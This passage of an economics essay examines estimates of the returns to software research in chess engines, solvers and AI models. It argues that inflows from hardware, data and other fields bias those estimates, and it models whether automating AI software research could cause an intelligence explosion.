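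The essay attributes the gap between ideas and growth to markets. It cites research by Decker and colleagues, who found that individual firms' productivity has grown as fast as before but that less productive firms have gained market share. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who explain most of the decline in competition by lagging firms' failure to catch up with the leaders.

This explanation can account for only part of the long-run fall in research productivity. Productivity fell 41-fold after the 1930s, and to explain that, markets would have to have become dozens of times worse at using ideas. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, the period the patent data cover, it fell only 1.7-fold, and a change in how markets work could plausibly explain much of that.

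Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. Firms may have started to patent smaller inventions, which would raise the count and lower the average value, as the stock market figures suggest. The breakthrough measure partly corrects for this, but an early patent in a field that later becomes crowded will resemble many later patents simply because there are so many, and computing became very crowded after 1977.

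The decline in growth that patents do not explain could come from a slower inflow of outside knowledge rather than from markets. Firms improve partly through knowledge they neither discover nor patent, such as better computers or methods from other industries. If less of this knowledge reached them, they would grow less for any given number of their own patents. Fort and colleagues' results fit this explanation as well as they fit the essay's.

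Evidence from manufacturing suggests that rivalry between firms is one reason for the difference. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census data from 1976 to 2018 and found that a firm's research now raises its own productivity more than it used to. They conclude that research must also be becoming obsolete faster, and they find that technological competition has risen sharply. If a company's advance quickly makes its rivals' earlier work worthless, each company can gain a great deal from research while the industry as a whole gains much less. In that case, r can be high for single firms but low for the economy, even if ideas are no harder to find.

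Competition and slow adoption affect economy-wide TFP more than they affect a technical measure such as transistors per chip, which rises as soon as one manufacturer sells a denser chip, whether or not other firms make good use of it. So some of the difference between chips and the economy may come from what happens to ideas after researchers find them. If so, the economy's β of 3.4 would be too pessimistic for forecasting how fast a technology itself will advance.

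## What estimates for software show and which inflows they hide

Software is well suited to measuring how fast a technology itself advances, because programmers can run old and new programs on the same computer and compare how much computation each uses. This comparison does not depend on prices or on how quickly firms adopt an idea. Erdil and colleagues used such comparisons to produce what seem to be the first systematic estimates of the returns to software research. In the simplest model of automated research, the threshold for explosive growth is a return of 1. Their estimate for a chess engine is slightly below 1, and their central estimates for four other fields are above it.

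### The chess engine

The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers estimate how much each update adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into reductions in computing time, with about 99 points equivalent to halving the time needed. This gave them 255 measurements of A between 2013 and 2024.

The measure of research effort was the number of tests that developers ran each day on Fishtest, their platform for trying out proposed changes. Faster computers let the same programmers run more tests, so this measure already counts some of the help from hardware as effort.

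The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% range is about 0.5 to 1.1, so the data do not rule out returns above 1.

Dividing growth rates gives a very different answer, but the method is valid only in steady growth. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23%, which would put r at 2.4. With the fitted exponents, however, 23% more tests a year could sustain efficiency growth of only 19%. The 55% growth rate would then be temporary, falling by about 17% of its own value each year.

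Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests affects progress at all. If it had no effect, a fit this good would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. When they fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, it predicted the rest only slightly better than a model that ignored effort.

The estimate for the American economy failed a similar check. Using the productivity data of Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25, close to the original figure of about 0.3. But they could not reject the hypothesis that measured research effort has no effect on TFP (p = 0.13). Effort and TFP rose together so closely that the 66 yearly observations contain only about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent ones would. The estimate of r is fairly precise, with a standard error of 0.06, but only if λ is assumed to be positive. That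 assumption is sensible, but it does not come from the data.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers listed in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. SAT solvers are programs that check whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error, and the researchers measured progress in it by how little practice the systems need.

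| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

A single growth rate cannot determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. Their starting range for r ran from about 0.03 to 37.5, with a median of 1. The data narrowed this range a great deal, but the results for computer vision and reinforcement learning were close to what dividing the two growth rates gives (1.45 and 1.66). These estimates therefore contain little information beyond those rates. One data point per field is also too few to test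 whether the model fits.

Epoch AI's summary of the paper describes none of the four medians as significantly above 1, but the 90% range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. That estimate has the weakest foundation, however. It relies on a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, which Erdil and colleagues combined with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware. The paper's figures imply that the number of SAT authors grew only about 8% a year, compared with about 64% in computer vision. Slower growth in effort makes r larger for a given rate of progress.

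### Estimates for AI companies

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended this work to language models. They first measured effort by the number of published papers, much as earlier work had counted authors. Their central estimate of r was again above 1, and it was higher than the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure based on OpenAI, using data from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimated that its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. The computation language models needed to reach the same performance fell about threefold each year. They combined computing and staff into one measure of effort, weighting each by its share of research spending, about two-thirds for computing and one-third for staff.

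When growth is this fast, the calculation has to use continuously compounded rates, which are 130% for computing, 85% for staff and 110% for software. Effort then grows at

0.67 × 130% + 0.33 × 85% = 115% a year

and r is 110/115, or about 0.96. So the direct measure puts r just below the threshold, while the count of papers puts it above. Ho and Whitfill add that r would be only a third as large if AI increased the research labour while the stock of computers stayed fixed.

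The weights are also uncertain, because they are based on the assumption that companies split their budgets efficiently between computers and people. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to study how far researchers can substitute for computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and the answer depended on which of two models they fitted.

The rate of software progress is even less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho from February 2026, puts it at about tenfold a year instead of threefold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Substituting these rates into the OpenAI calculation gives:

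| Software progress per year | r |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 |

Ho writes that his new guess should raise estimates of r several-fold, but in this calculation it only doubles r, because tenfold growth is 2.1 times as fast as threefold growth with continuous compounding. He is also unsure whether progress was this fast before companies began to do so much training after the main training run. Another reason the estimates are too high, he argues, is that some measured software progress comes from running the same algorithms at a larger scale. On balance, he considers a software explosion less likely than he did before.

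### How an inflow gets into the estimate of r

Erdil and colleagues list spillovers from neighbouring fields among the inputs that such estimates can miss. To see what happens when an economist misses one, it helps to write the idea production function with a supplier in logarithms:

log(growth rate of A_i) = constant + λ·log R_i − β·log A_i + φ_ij·log A_j

A linear regression needs this form. An economist without data on the supplier has to leave out the last term, but the supplier's effect is still in the growth rates. The regression assigns it to whichever of the remaining variables moved at the same time.

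Research effort is one of these variables. Suppose λ is 0.5 and 100 programmers improve a program by 10% in a year. A new technique then arrives from another field, and 50 more programmers join because they expect quick gains. Progress doubles to 20% a year, though the extra programmers alone would have raised it only to about 12%. An economist who does not know about the technique sees that progress doubled when the workforce grew by half, and concludes that λ is 1.7.

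When a supplier advances along with the field's own technology level, its contributions offset some of the fishing-out, so an economist trying to estimate β instead estimates the lower effective exponent, β_eff.

The first mistake makes λ too high and the second makes β too low, so both raise the estimate of r. In general, if log A_j tends to move with a·log R_i + b·log A_i, the regression estimates λ + φ_ij·a instead of λ, and β − φ_ij·b instead of β. A common remedy is to add a time trend, which absorbs an inflow that grows steadily. But the trend also absorbs steady growth in research effort, which may leave too little variation to estimate λ.

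The bias can also be downward. If an inflow weakens over time, as Bloom and colleagues considered for computer chips, the economist mistakes the weaker inflow for fishing-out. An upward bias seems more likely in software because neural networks and faster computers became more useful over time.

In steady growth, a field's own returns equal its apparent returns multiplied by the share of progress that its own research produced. For the median estimate to fall to 1, inflows would need to account for 7% of progress in linear programming, 30% in computer vision, 37% in reinforcement learning and 72% in SAT solvers. The first three shares seem plausible for fields that borrow mathematics, software tools and hardware from elsewhere, but Erdil and colleagues did not measure how much of each field's progress came from inflows.

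The same inflow of outside ideas distorts the estimate of r more in a field whose own effort grows slowly. If outside ideas add 8 percentage points a year to efficiency growth, they raise the apparent r of SAT solvers by about 1, because the number of authors grew only about 8% a year. The same inflow would raise the apparent r of computer vision by about 0.13.

Estimates of λ above 1 could be a sign of a hidden inflow, since duplicated work should keep λ below 1. The median λ is above 1 in all four fields, reaching 2.1 for SAT solvers. But these values are only weak evidence of an inflow, because Erdil and colleagues used a prior median of 1 for both λ and β, and fast progress relative to effort pushes λ up and β down even without any inflow.

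### Counting effort that served other purposes

Measured effort can also include people who were working on something else. A search for papers on linear programming, for example, finds authors who use existing solvers to plan bus routes as well as authors who make solvers faster.

Counting authors who only use solvers does not bias the estimate if their number grows at the same rate as the number who improve them, because the estimate depends on the growth of effort, not its level. But suppose 100 researchers improve solvers and another 100 only use them. The first group grows 5% a year, the second grows 15%, and the true r is 1.5. Solvers then improve 7.5% a year while the total number of authors initially grows 10%, so the apparent r is 0.75.

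The OpenAI estimate may have the same fault, because it uses the company's headcount. If the number of sales and support staff grew faster than the number of researchers, research effort grew more slowly than the calculation assumes, and r is above 0.96.

Ho and Whitfill make a related argument about spillovers. Language models commonly use "residual connections" between the layers of a neural network, an idea that drew heavily on earlier work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, and a measure based on OpenAI excludes academic research. Academic researchers and their computers have probably grown in number more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the true returns may be higher than their estimates.

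This seems to contradict the argument that missing inflows make r too high, but the two corrections measure different things. Suppose the relevant outside research grows 40% a year, compared with 115% for OpenAI's effort, and that a 1% increase in either one raises software efficiency by the same amount. Software progress of 110% a year then gives three values:

| What the estimate measures | r |
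|---|---|
| All progress credited to OpenAI's effort | 0.96 |
| Returns when OpenAI's effort and outside research grow together | 1.42 |
| Returns to OpenAI's effort when outside research stands still | 0.71 |

Ho and Whitfill's correction gives the second value, and a correction for an omitted inflow gives the third. Either can be right, depending on whether the outside researchers also speed up. The uncorrected estimate falls between the two and is right in neither case. Ho and Whitfill also mention that academic ideas may be less useful than they appear, because many may not work at the scale of the largest models. If so, all three values are closer together.

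### Stockfish without its neural network

Stockfish's jump in playing strength in 2020 came from NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates board positions. NNUE originated in programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so it is an inflow with a known date, though from a fairly close field.

Erdil and colleagues allow for sudden jumps in their model, but they assume that more tests produce more jumps. That is reasonable for breakthroughs by Stockfish's own programmers, but not for NNUE, because running more tests on a chess engine would not have led shogi programmers to invent it sooner.

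Removing the jump lowers r for two reasons. First, it reduces Stockfish's average growth while leaving the growth in tests unchanged. Second, it raises β, which measures how much the productivity of testing fell for a given rise in efficiency. If Stockfish improved 55% a year, it was on average about 20 times as efficient in the years after the jump as in the years before. Removing a gain of 100 Elo points, which is equivalent to doubling efficiency, reduces this to about 10 times, so the same fall in productivity corresponds to a smaller rise in efficiency. The table shows rough calculations for two assumed sizes of the jump, with λ held at its fitted value.

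| Gain removed | r from dividing growth rates | r with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 Elo points | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| 200 Elo points | 1.8 | 0.44 |

The last column probably exaggerates the change, because it derives β entirely from the difference between the two periods. The actual estimate also uses the slowdown within each period, which the jump does not affect. A proper answer would require refitting the model without the jump, but the direction of the change is fairly clear, and it makes the chess data somewhat stronger evidence against explosive growth from a field's own research.

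Removing the entire jump may be too much or too little. Part of the gain was the Stockfish programmers' own, because they had to adapt the network to chess and make it work with the rest of the engine. But a new way to evaluate positions also gives programmers new things to improve. If NNUE made some of the progress after 2020 easy, the inflow continued after the jump, and own-field returns are lower than a calculation that removes only the jump would show.

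Another problem is that effort may respond to how promising a field looks, as Erdil and colleagues acknowledge. If developers ran more tests after 2020 because the network had opened up new possibilities, the regression would attribute to the tests gains that the network made possible. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changed the number of tests without otherwise affecting progress, but found no suitable measure. An example would be a large supplier of computers leaving Fishtest for unrelated reasons, which would reduce the number of tests but not the supply of ideas.

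### Data that would separate own research from inflows

Stockfish would be the easiest place to start, because its developers already estimate the rating gain from each update. Someone who knows the history of chess programming could record where the idea in each update came from and build one series for Stockfish's own ideas and another for borrowed ones. An economist could then estimate r from the first series and include the second as a separate influence on the programmers' productivity.

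Language models are harder to analyze this way because companies do not publish dated lists of the ideas they add, and the ideas depend on each other. Researchers can remove one idea from a finished model and measure how much worse the model gets, but this overstates the idea's contribution if later ideas were designed to work with it. So the order in which researchers remove ideas affects how much of the gain they attribute to other fields.

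An experiment could avoid these problems by keeping outside knowledge and hardware fixed. Two teams of similar ability would start with the same software and computers, but one team would be twice as large, and neither could use results published after the start. If the larger team progressed 30% faster, λ would be about 0.38. If each team's rate of percentage improvement had halved by the time it had tripled the software's efficiency, β would be about 0.63. Own-field returns would then be about 0.6.

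Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would cover parts of this. They would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets to see how much a shortage of computing slows discovery. They would also test whether ideas that work in small training runs work in large ones, and measure how much of software progress comes from better data. But none of these experiments holds outside ideas fixed, so they would separate the effects of the field's own research from those of hardware better than from those of other fields. Ho and Whitfill also warn that testing ideas at the largest scale takes as much computing as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

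In a short experiment, a team might also use up the improvements that are quickest to make without coming close to exhausting the field. The measured β would then be too high for a forecast over several years. A long experiment would avoid this, but the participants would find it increasingly hard to ignore what the rest of the field was discovering.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic about experiments in general. It argues that any experiment in the next year or two would involve AI systems that cannot do all the research themselves, so the experiment would show diminishing returns even if a more capable system could sustain an explosion. This is a strong objection to using experiments with today's AI systems to predict fully automated research. It applies less to experiments with human teams, who can already do every part of the work.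 Those experiments would show how quickly a field runs out of ideas when nothing new comes in from outside.

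## What AI software takes from hardware, mathematics and other fields

No experiment holds outside knowledge fixed, so the best available approach is to examine each outside contribution to AI software separately. The largest comes from computing hardware, which helps in two ways. More computing power makes research more productive by letting researchers run more and bigger experiments. It also makes some existing algorithms more valuable without further research, much as fertiliser raised the yield of crop varieties that farmers already grew.

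### Computing power for experiments

AI companies use most of their development computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of released models and 90% into training runs that did not directly produce a public product. The proportions look similar at Chinese companies. Companies evidently think experiments are worth their cost, but these shares do not measure how much progress would slow with fewer of them.

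Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much computation successful ideas had needed. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation in the experiments that first introduced each one. The table gives four examples and expresses their hardware as an equivalent number of H100s, the Nvidia chips many AI companies used at the time.

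| Innovation | Operations in the published experiments | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into pieces (2016) | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, the design of most language models (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips (2020) | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, a faster version of a Transformer's main step (2022) | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |

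One H100 at full speed could repeat every experiment in the original Transformer paper in about 11 hours. Barnett calculates that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations.

But the number of operations behind each innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost no computation. Computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips do not explain the rise.

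One explanation is fishing-out, meaning that researchers have already found the ideas that small experiments can reveal. If that is right and a company's computing power stopped growing, then after about two and a half years it could run only a tenth as many sufficiently large experiments. The other explanation is that researchers use whatever hardware they have. Barnett found that teams with more hardware used more computation, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

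His figures also leave out failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea holds up in large models. The computing left out could be large, because companies use so much of their computing power for experiments. But researchers with less computing power would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so the published totals do not show the minimum an idea requires.

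Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for experiments as one of the strongest objections to runaway software progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* answers that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Barnett's trend fits this answer somewhat poorly, since the computation behind each innovation rose while software was becoming much more efficient. But researchers had little reason to limit their use of computation in those years, because their supply of it was growing quickly.

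### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Most estimates of software progress assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They were trying to explain the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the computation needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

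Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. Most of the modern components each saved less than half of the computation. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the older neural network it displaced. At this small scale, all the improvements together reduced computation by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

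They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to about 10^22 operations, a typical training run for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
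|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The first two gains grow with scale. In training runs of 10^16 operations, about a million times smaller, all the changes together would produce a gain of only about 20-fold, a little over a third of the total in logarithmic terms. The rest of the gain became available only because companies bought more computing power.

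Measured progress can therefore continue without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers of the same design, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays constant, but their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year if computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as they have for notable models. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the measured advantage over the LSTM by about 2.2.

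The evidence for this is strong at small scales but weak at large ones. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures depend on extending a trend across five orders of magnitude, an objection Epoch AI raises in its essay on software progress. Ho and colleagues looked for changes in how performance scales and found them negligible, although they used published results from many different models rather than controlled experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM. When they made the difference in scaling 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The conclusion that scale matters therefore seems more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

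Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for automated research. In it, capability equals training computation, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms, A. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the company has more computing power.

They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same data. Perhaps researchers found algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. Researchers would then have had little reason to look for algorithms that get more out of a fixed amount of computing power, and they could not have tested algorithms that needed far more than was available. If computing power stopped growing, research could turn to small-scale algorithms, which some academic groups with small budgets already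 study. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that these neglected algorithms would bring comparable gains. The gains from running known algorithms at a larger scale would stop as soon as training runs stopped growing.

### Why algorithms and hardware improved together

People suspected that software progress depends on hardware long before large language models existed. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) reviewed SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In these areas, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs, for example, improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware seemed to account for around half of that.

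The economist Robin Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's report, thought the similarity between hardware and algorithm progress needed an explanation. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he pointed out that huge companies make hardware in a highly coordinated way, while algorithms come from many small groups that copy one another. Yet both had improved much faster than almost any other technology. On one production-planning problem, computers became 43 million times faster over 15 years. Better processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

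Hanson suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but that researchers cannot explore most of them until hardware improves. He later added that people may already know better algorithms that do not work on small machines. These suggestions anticipated the two routes from better hardware to better algorithms that researchers now study, experiments and scale. He concluded that algorithms were less likely to make huge gains by improving themselves.

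His explanation can also be tested. Processors had by then almost stopped getting faster at tasks that must run one step after another, but were still improving at tasks that can run in parallel. If better hardware drives better algorithms, progress on algorithms for step-by-step tasks should have slowed while parallel algorithms kept improving.

The similarity may partly reflect which problems people chose to study. Grace warned that reports tend to feature algorithms that improved quickly. In SAT competitions, which are less prone to this bias, solvers improved by only 5 to 15% a year. That is much slower than both hardware progress and the doubling every two years behind the high estimate of r for SAT solvers.

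Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* draws the same lesson as Hanson and cautions that software may have progressed quickly only because hardware did too.

Rising spending may instead have driven both the growth in computing power and the progress in software. A company with a bigger budget buys more chips and hires more researchers, so its software would improve faster even if the extra chips did nothing for research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff, computing power and software efficiency have each recently grown about threefold a year, so we cannot tell from these growth rates whether staff or computing power drove the software gains.

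Over longer periods, computing grew faster than the number of researchers. According to an informal estimate in the LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the computing available for AI experiments grew about 100 million-fold in 13 years, or roughly 4.1-fold a year. The number of people doing leading AI research grew between 1,000- and 10,000-fold, or roughly 1.7- to 2-fold a year. In principle, economists could use this difference to separate the effect of computing on software progress from the effect of people. But they would need to know how the pace of software progress changed over the same 13 years, and even its average is very uncertain.

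Another way to separate them is to use changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. Whitfill and Wu did this, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

Spending explains recent language models better than it explains Grace's older cases, since many of those algorithms came from small groups whose budgets did not grow like an AI company's. It probably accounts for some of the recent association, but it does not explain Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, where the Transformer's advantage grew with computation even though no researchers were added.

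### Data

Better training data also count as software progress in most estimates, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data may account for most of this progress. Companies used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they filter their data heavily, add AI-written text and pay outside experts. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

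Some of this progress is computing power in another form. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The essay's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% as much training computation. That 3% doesn't include the computation needed to train BERT first.

AI systems kept improving in the year before the essay appeared in February 2026, even though training computation grew little. Data could help explain this improvement, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain.

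If software research alone sped up, some data would also arrive faster. AI systems could write more training text and design more practice tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues think data for the later stages of training may be easy to expand this way. They expect a one-time gain from filtering web text. Experts in other subjects would still supply their knowledge no faster than before, unless AI systems could replace them too.

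### Ideas from mathematics, physics and neuroscience

Ideas from distant fields have usually taken a long time to reach AI. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are an example. To train one, researchers add random noise to pictures until nothing recognisable is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and co-authors introduced the method in 2015 in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. They drew on statistical physics, including a result Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997. Researchers at Berkeley first used diffusion to produce high-quality images in 2020.

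Convolutional neural networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, took decades to develop. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in 1962 how cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges. Kunihiko Fukushima built a neural network on similar principles in 1980. In 2012, a large convolutional network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, with the help of graphics chips and a much larger set of labelled images.

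Even ideas from computer science can take a long time to reach AI software. Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding in 1994 as a way to compress files, and researchers adapted it for machine translation 22 years later.

In these three cases, the delays before the first use in AI were 18, 18 and 22 years. They are similar partly by luck, since the delay depends on which earlier work is counted as the source, and diffusion models also rely on mathematics much older than Jarzynski's. The examples are also all successes, so they don't show how many outside ideas researchers tried without result. Still, they suggest that AI research can keep using other fields' discoveries for decades after they appear.

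Citation studies suggest that new work in other fields plays a small part in day-to-day AI research. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle et al., 2023) examined about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Fewer than 8% of the citations in these papers went to linguistics, and fewer than 3% to mathematics or psychology. An index of how widely the citations were spread across fields, which is zero when they all go to a single field, fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

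Language models would not work without calculus, linear algebra and probability theory, but hardly anyone cites the people who invented them. Low citation shares for mathematics mainly show that researchers make little direct use of recent mathematics. Like patent networks, citation shares show where knowledge came from but not how much it sped up research. The field grew so much that it could have cited more mathematics every year while the share going to mathematics fell, so the decline in the index does not mean that the field is taking in less outside knowledge.

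Faster software research could help AI researchers find and adapt what physicists and neuroscientists have already published, especially if an AI system can read far more of it than a person can. It would not lead those scientists to discover more.

### What AI gives back

AI also helps the fields that supply it, but the measured effects are small so far. In 2021 Google researchers described in *Nature* a system, now called AlphaChip, that arranges the components of a computer chip. Google says it has used the system for several generations of its own AI chips, but the system's advantage over other methods is disputed. Outside researchers who tried to reproduce the method reported that established software did as well or better. Google replied that these researchers had skipped an important stage of training.

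In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program and an automatic test selects the versions that work best. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and faster code that cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Outsiders cannot check these figures, but even if they are right, the effect on the supply of computing is minor. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth in AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite, total capacity rises 0.7% in about two days.

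AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are easier to confirm. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method for that case, and anyone can verify this by checking the algebra. However, AI researchers make so little direct use of recent mathematics that even a large increase in correct proofs might have little effect on software for some years. An improvement to a calculation that AI systems perform constantly could help much sooner.

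Money may be the strongest way AI software supports hardware in return. Companies can spend revenue from AI products on chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year. But investors still finance much of these companies' spending, so revenue alone does not yet determine how fast the supply of computing grows.

### A stock of old ideas and a flow of new ones

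If AI software research sped up but the fields that supply it did not, these inflows would not all run short at the same time. Part of each inflow is a stock that researchers can already use, while the rest has to keep arriving from those fields.

| Inflow | Available now | Has to keep arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for experiments | Existing chips, and ideas small enough to test on them | More chips, if the remaining ideas need larger experiments |
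| Scale-dependent algorithms | The gains at today's scale | Larger training runs |
| Data | Existing text, and text that AI systems can write | Knowledge that only human experts or new measurements can supply |
| Mathematics, physics and neuroscience | Decades of published results | New results, after researchers have used the old ones |

A backlog of unused ideas from other fields delays the effect of slow progress in those fields. Suppose AI research uses outside ideas 20 years after publication and takes up one year's worth of them each year, so that it has a backlog of 20 years' worth. If software research becomes ten times as fast, it uses ten years' worth each year while other fields add only one. The backlog shrinks by nine years' worth annually and runs out after about 2.2 years. By then, software has advanced as far as it would have in 22 years at the old pace. With a thirtyfold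 speed-up, the backlog lasts only eight months, but software still makes nearly 21 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

The backlog is probably less useful than this calculation assumes. Researchers have presumably already used many of the best ideas, so the rest would take more work to adapt. Other ideas, such as convolutional networks, went unused because the hardware was too weak, and faster software research would not fix that. The calculation fits mathematics best, since a proof from 2006 is as usable as one from 2026. It is least accurate for scale-dependent algorithms, which need larger training runs that a backlog cannot supply.

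While a backlog of outside ideas lasts, a field can seem less dependent on the fields that supply its ideas than it is. An economist who measured software's returns in the first two years of the tenfold speed-up would see outside ideas arriving as fast as the research could use them. The effective exponent would still include the help from those ideas, and would rise towards software's own β only once the backlog had run out.

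## What happens if only AI software research is automated

AI companies may automate software research before anyone automates chip design, mathematics or physics. Copies of an AI system that can write and test training code could start work on existing computers straight away, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. AI would then speed up software research, while people continued to advance the other fields it draws on at roughly the old pace.

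The two-field example used earlier to derive the exponents shows what could happen. Let AI software be the field with λ = 1 and β = 1.25, and hardware its supplier, with φ_ij = 0.5. While people did the software research, their effort grew 20% a year, hardware improved 16% a year and software 22.4%. These numbers are illustrative, and real AI software has probably improved several times as fast.

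### One automated field and one supplier

Once AI systems do all the software research, R = c · A, as in Epoch AI's model, with the computing power c held fixed. With H for the level of hardware technology, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = constant · A^(1 − 1.25) · H^0.5 = constant · A^(−0.25) · H^0.5

Doubling A doubles research effort, but fishing-out cuts what each unit of effort achieves to 42% of its previous level, so the growth rate falls by 16%. Doubling H raises the growth rate by 41%, because better chips make the same research more productive.

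Each year, then, hardware pushes software's growth rate up by half of hardware's own growth rate, and fishing-out pulls it down by a quarter of software's. Suppose the AI researchers start out exactly as productive as the people they replace, so that software still grows 22.4% a year. Its growth rate at first rises by 8% − 5.6% = 2.4% of its own value per year. But the drag gets stronger as software speeds up. The two forces cancel when a quarter of software's growth equals 8%, which happens at

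growth rate of A = φ_ij · g_j / (β − λ) = 0.5 × 16% / 0.25 = 32% a year

Automation therefore raises software growth from 22.4% to 32% a year, and no further. The rate then depends on how fast hardware improves. If hardware improved only 8% a year, software growth would settle at 16%, less than the 19.2% that a human workforce growing 20% a year would sustain.

An analyst who knew only software's history would see apparent returns of 1.12 and infer an effective β of 0.89 with no supplier. The exponent on A would then be 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. Because this exponent is positive, the analyst would expect an explosion, with technology becoming infinite after about 42 years.

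| Years after automation | Growth the analyst predicts | Growth if hardware keeps improving 16% a year | Growth if hardware stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 25.5% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 26.8% | 14.4% |
| 20 | 43.1% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| 30 | 80.0% | 30.8% | 8.4% |

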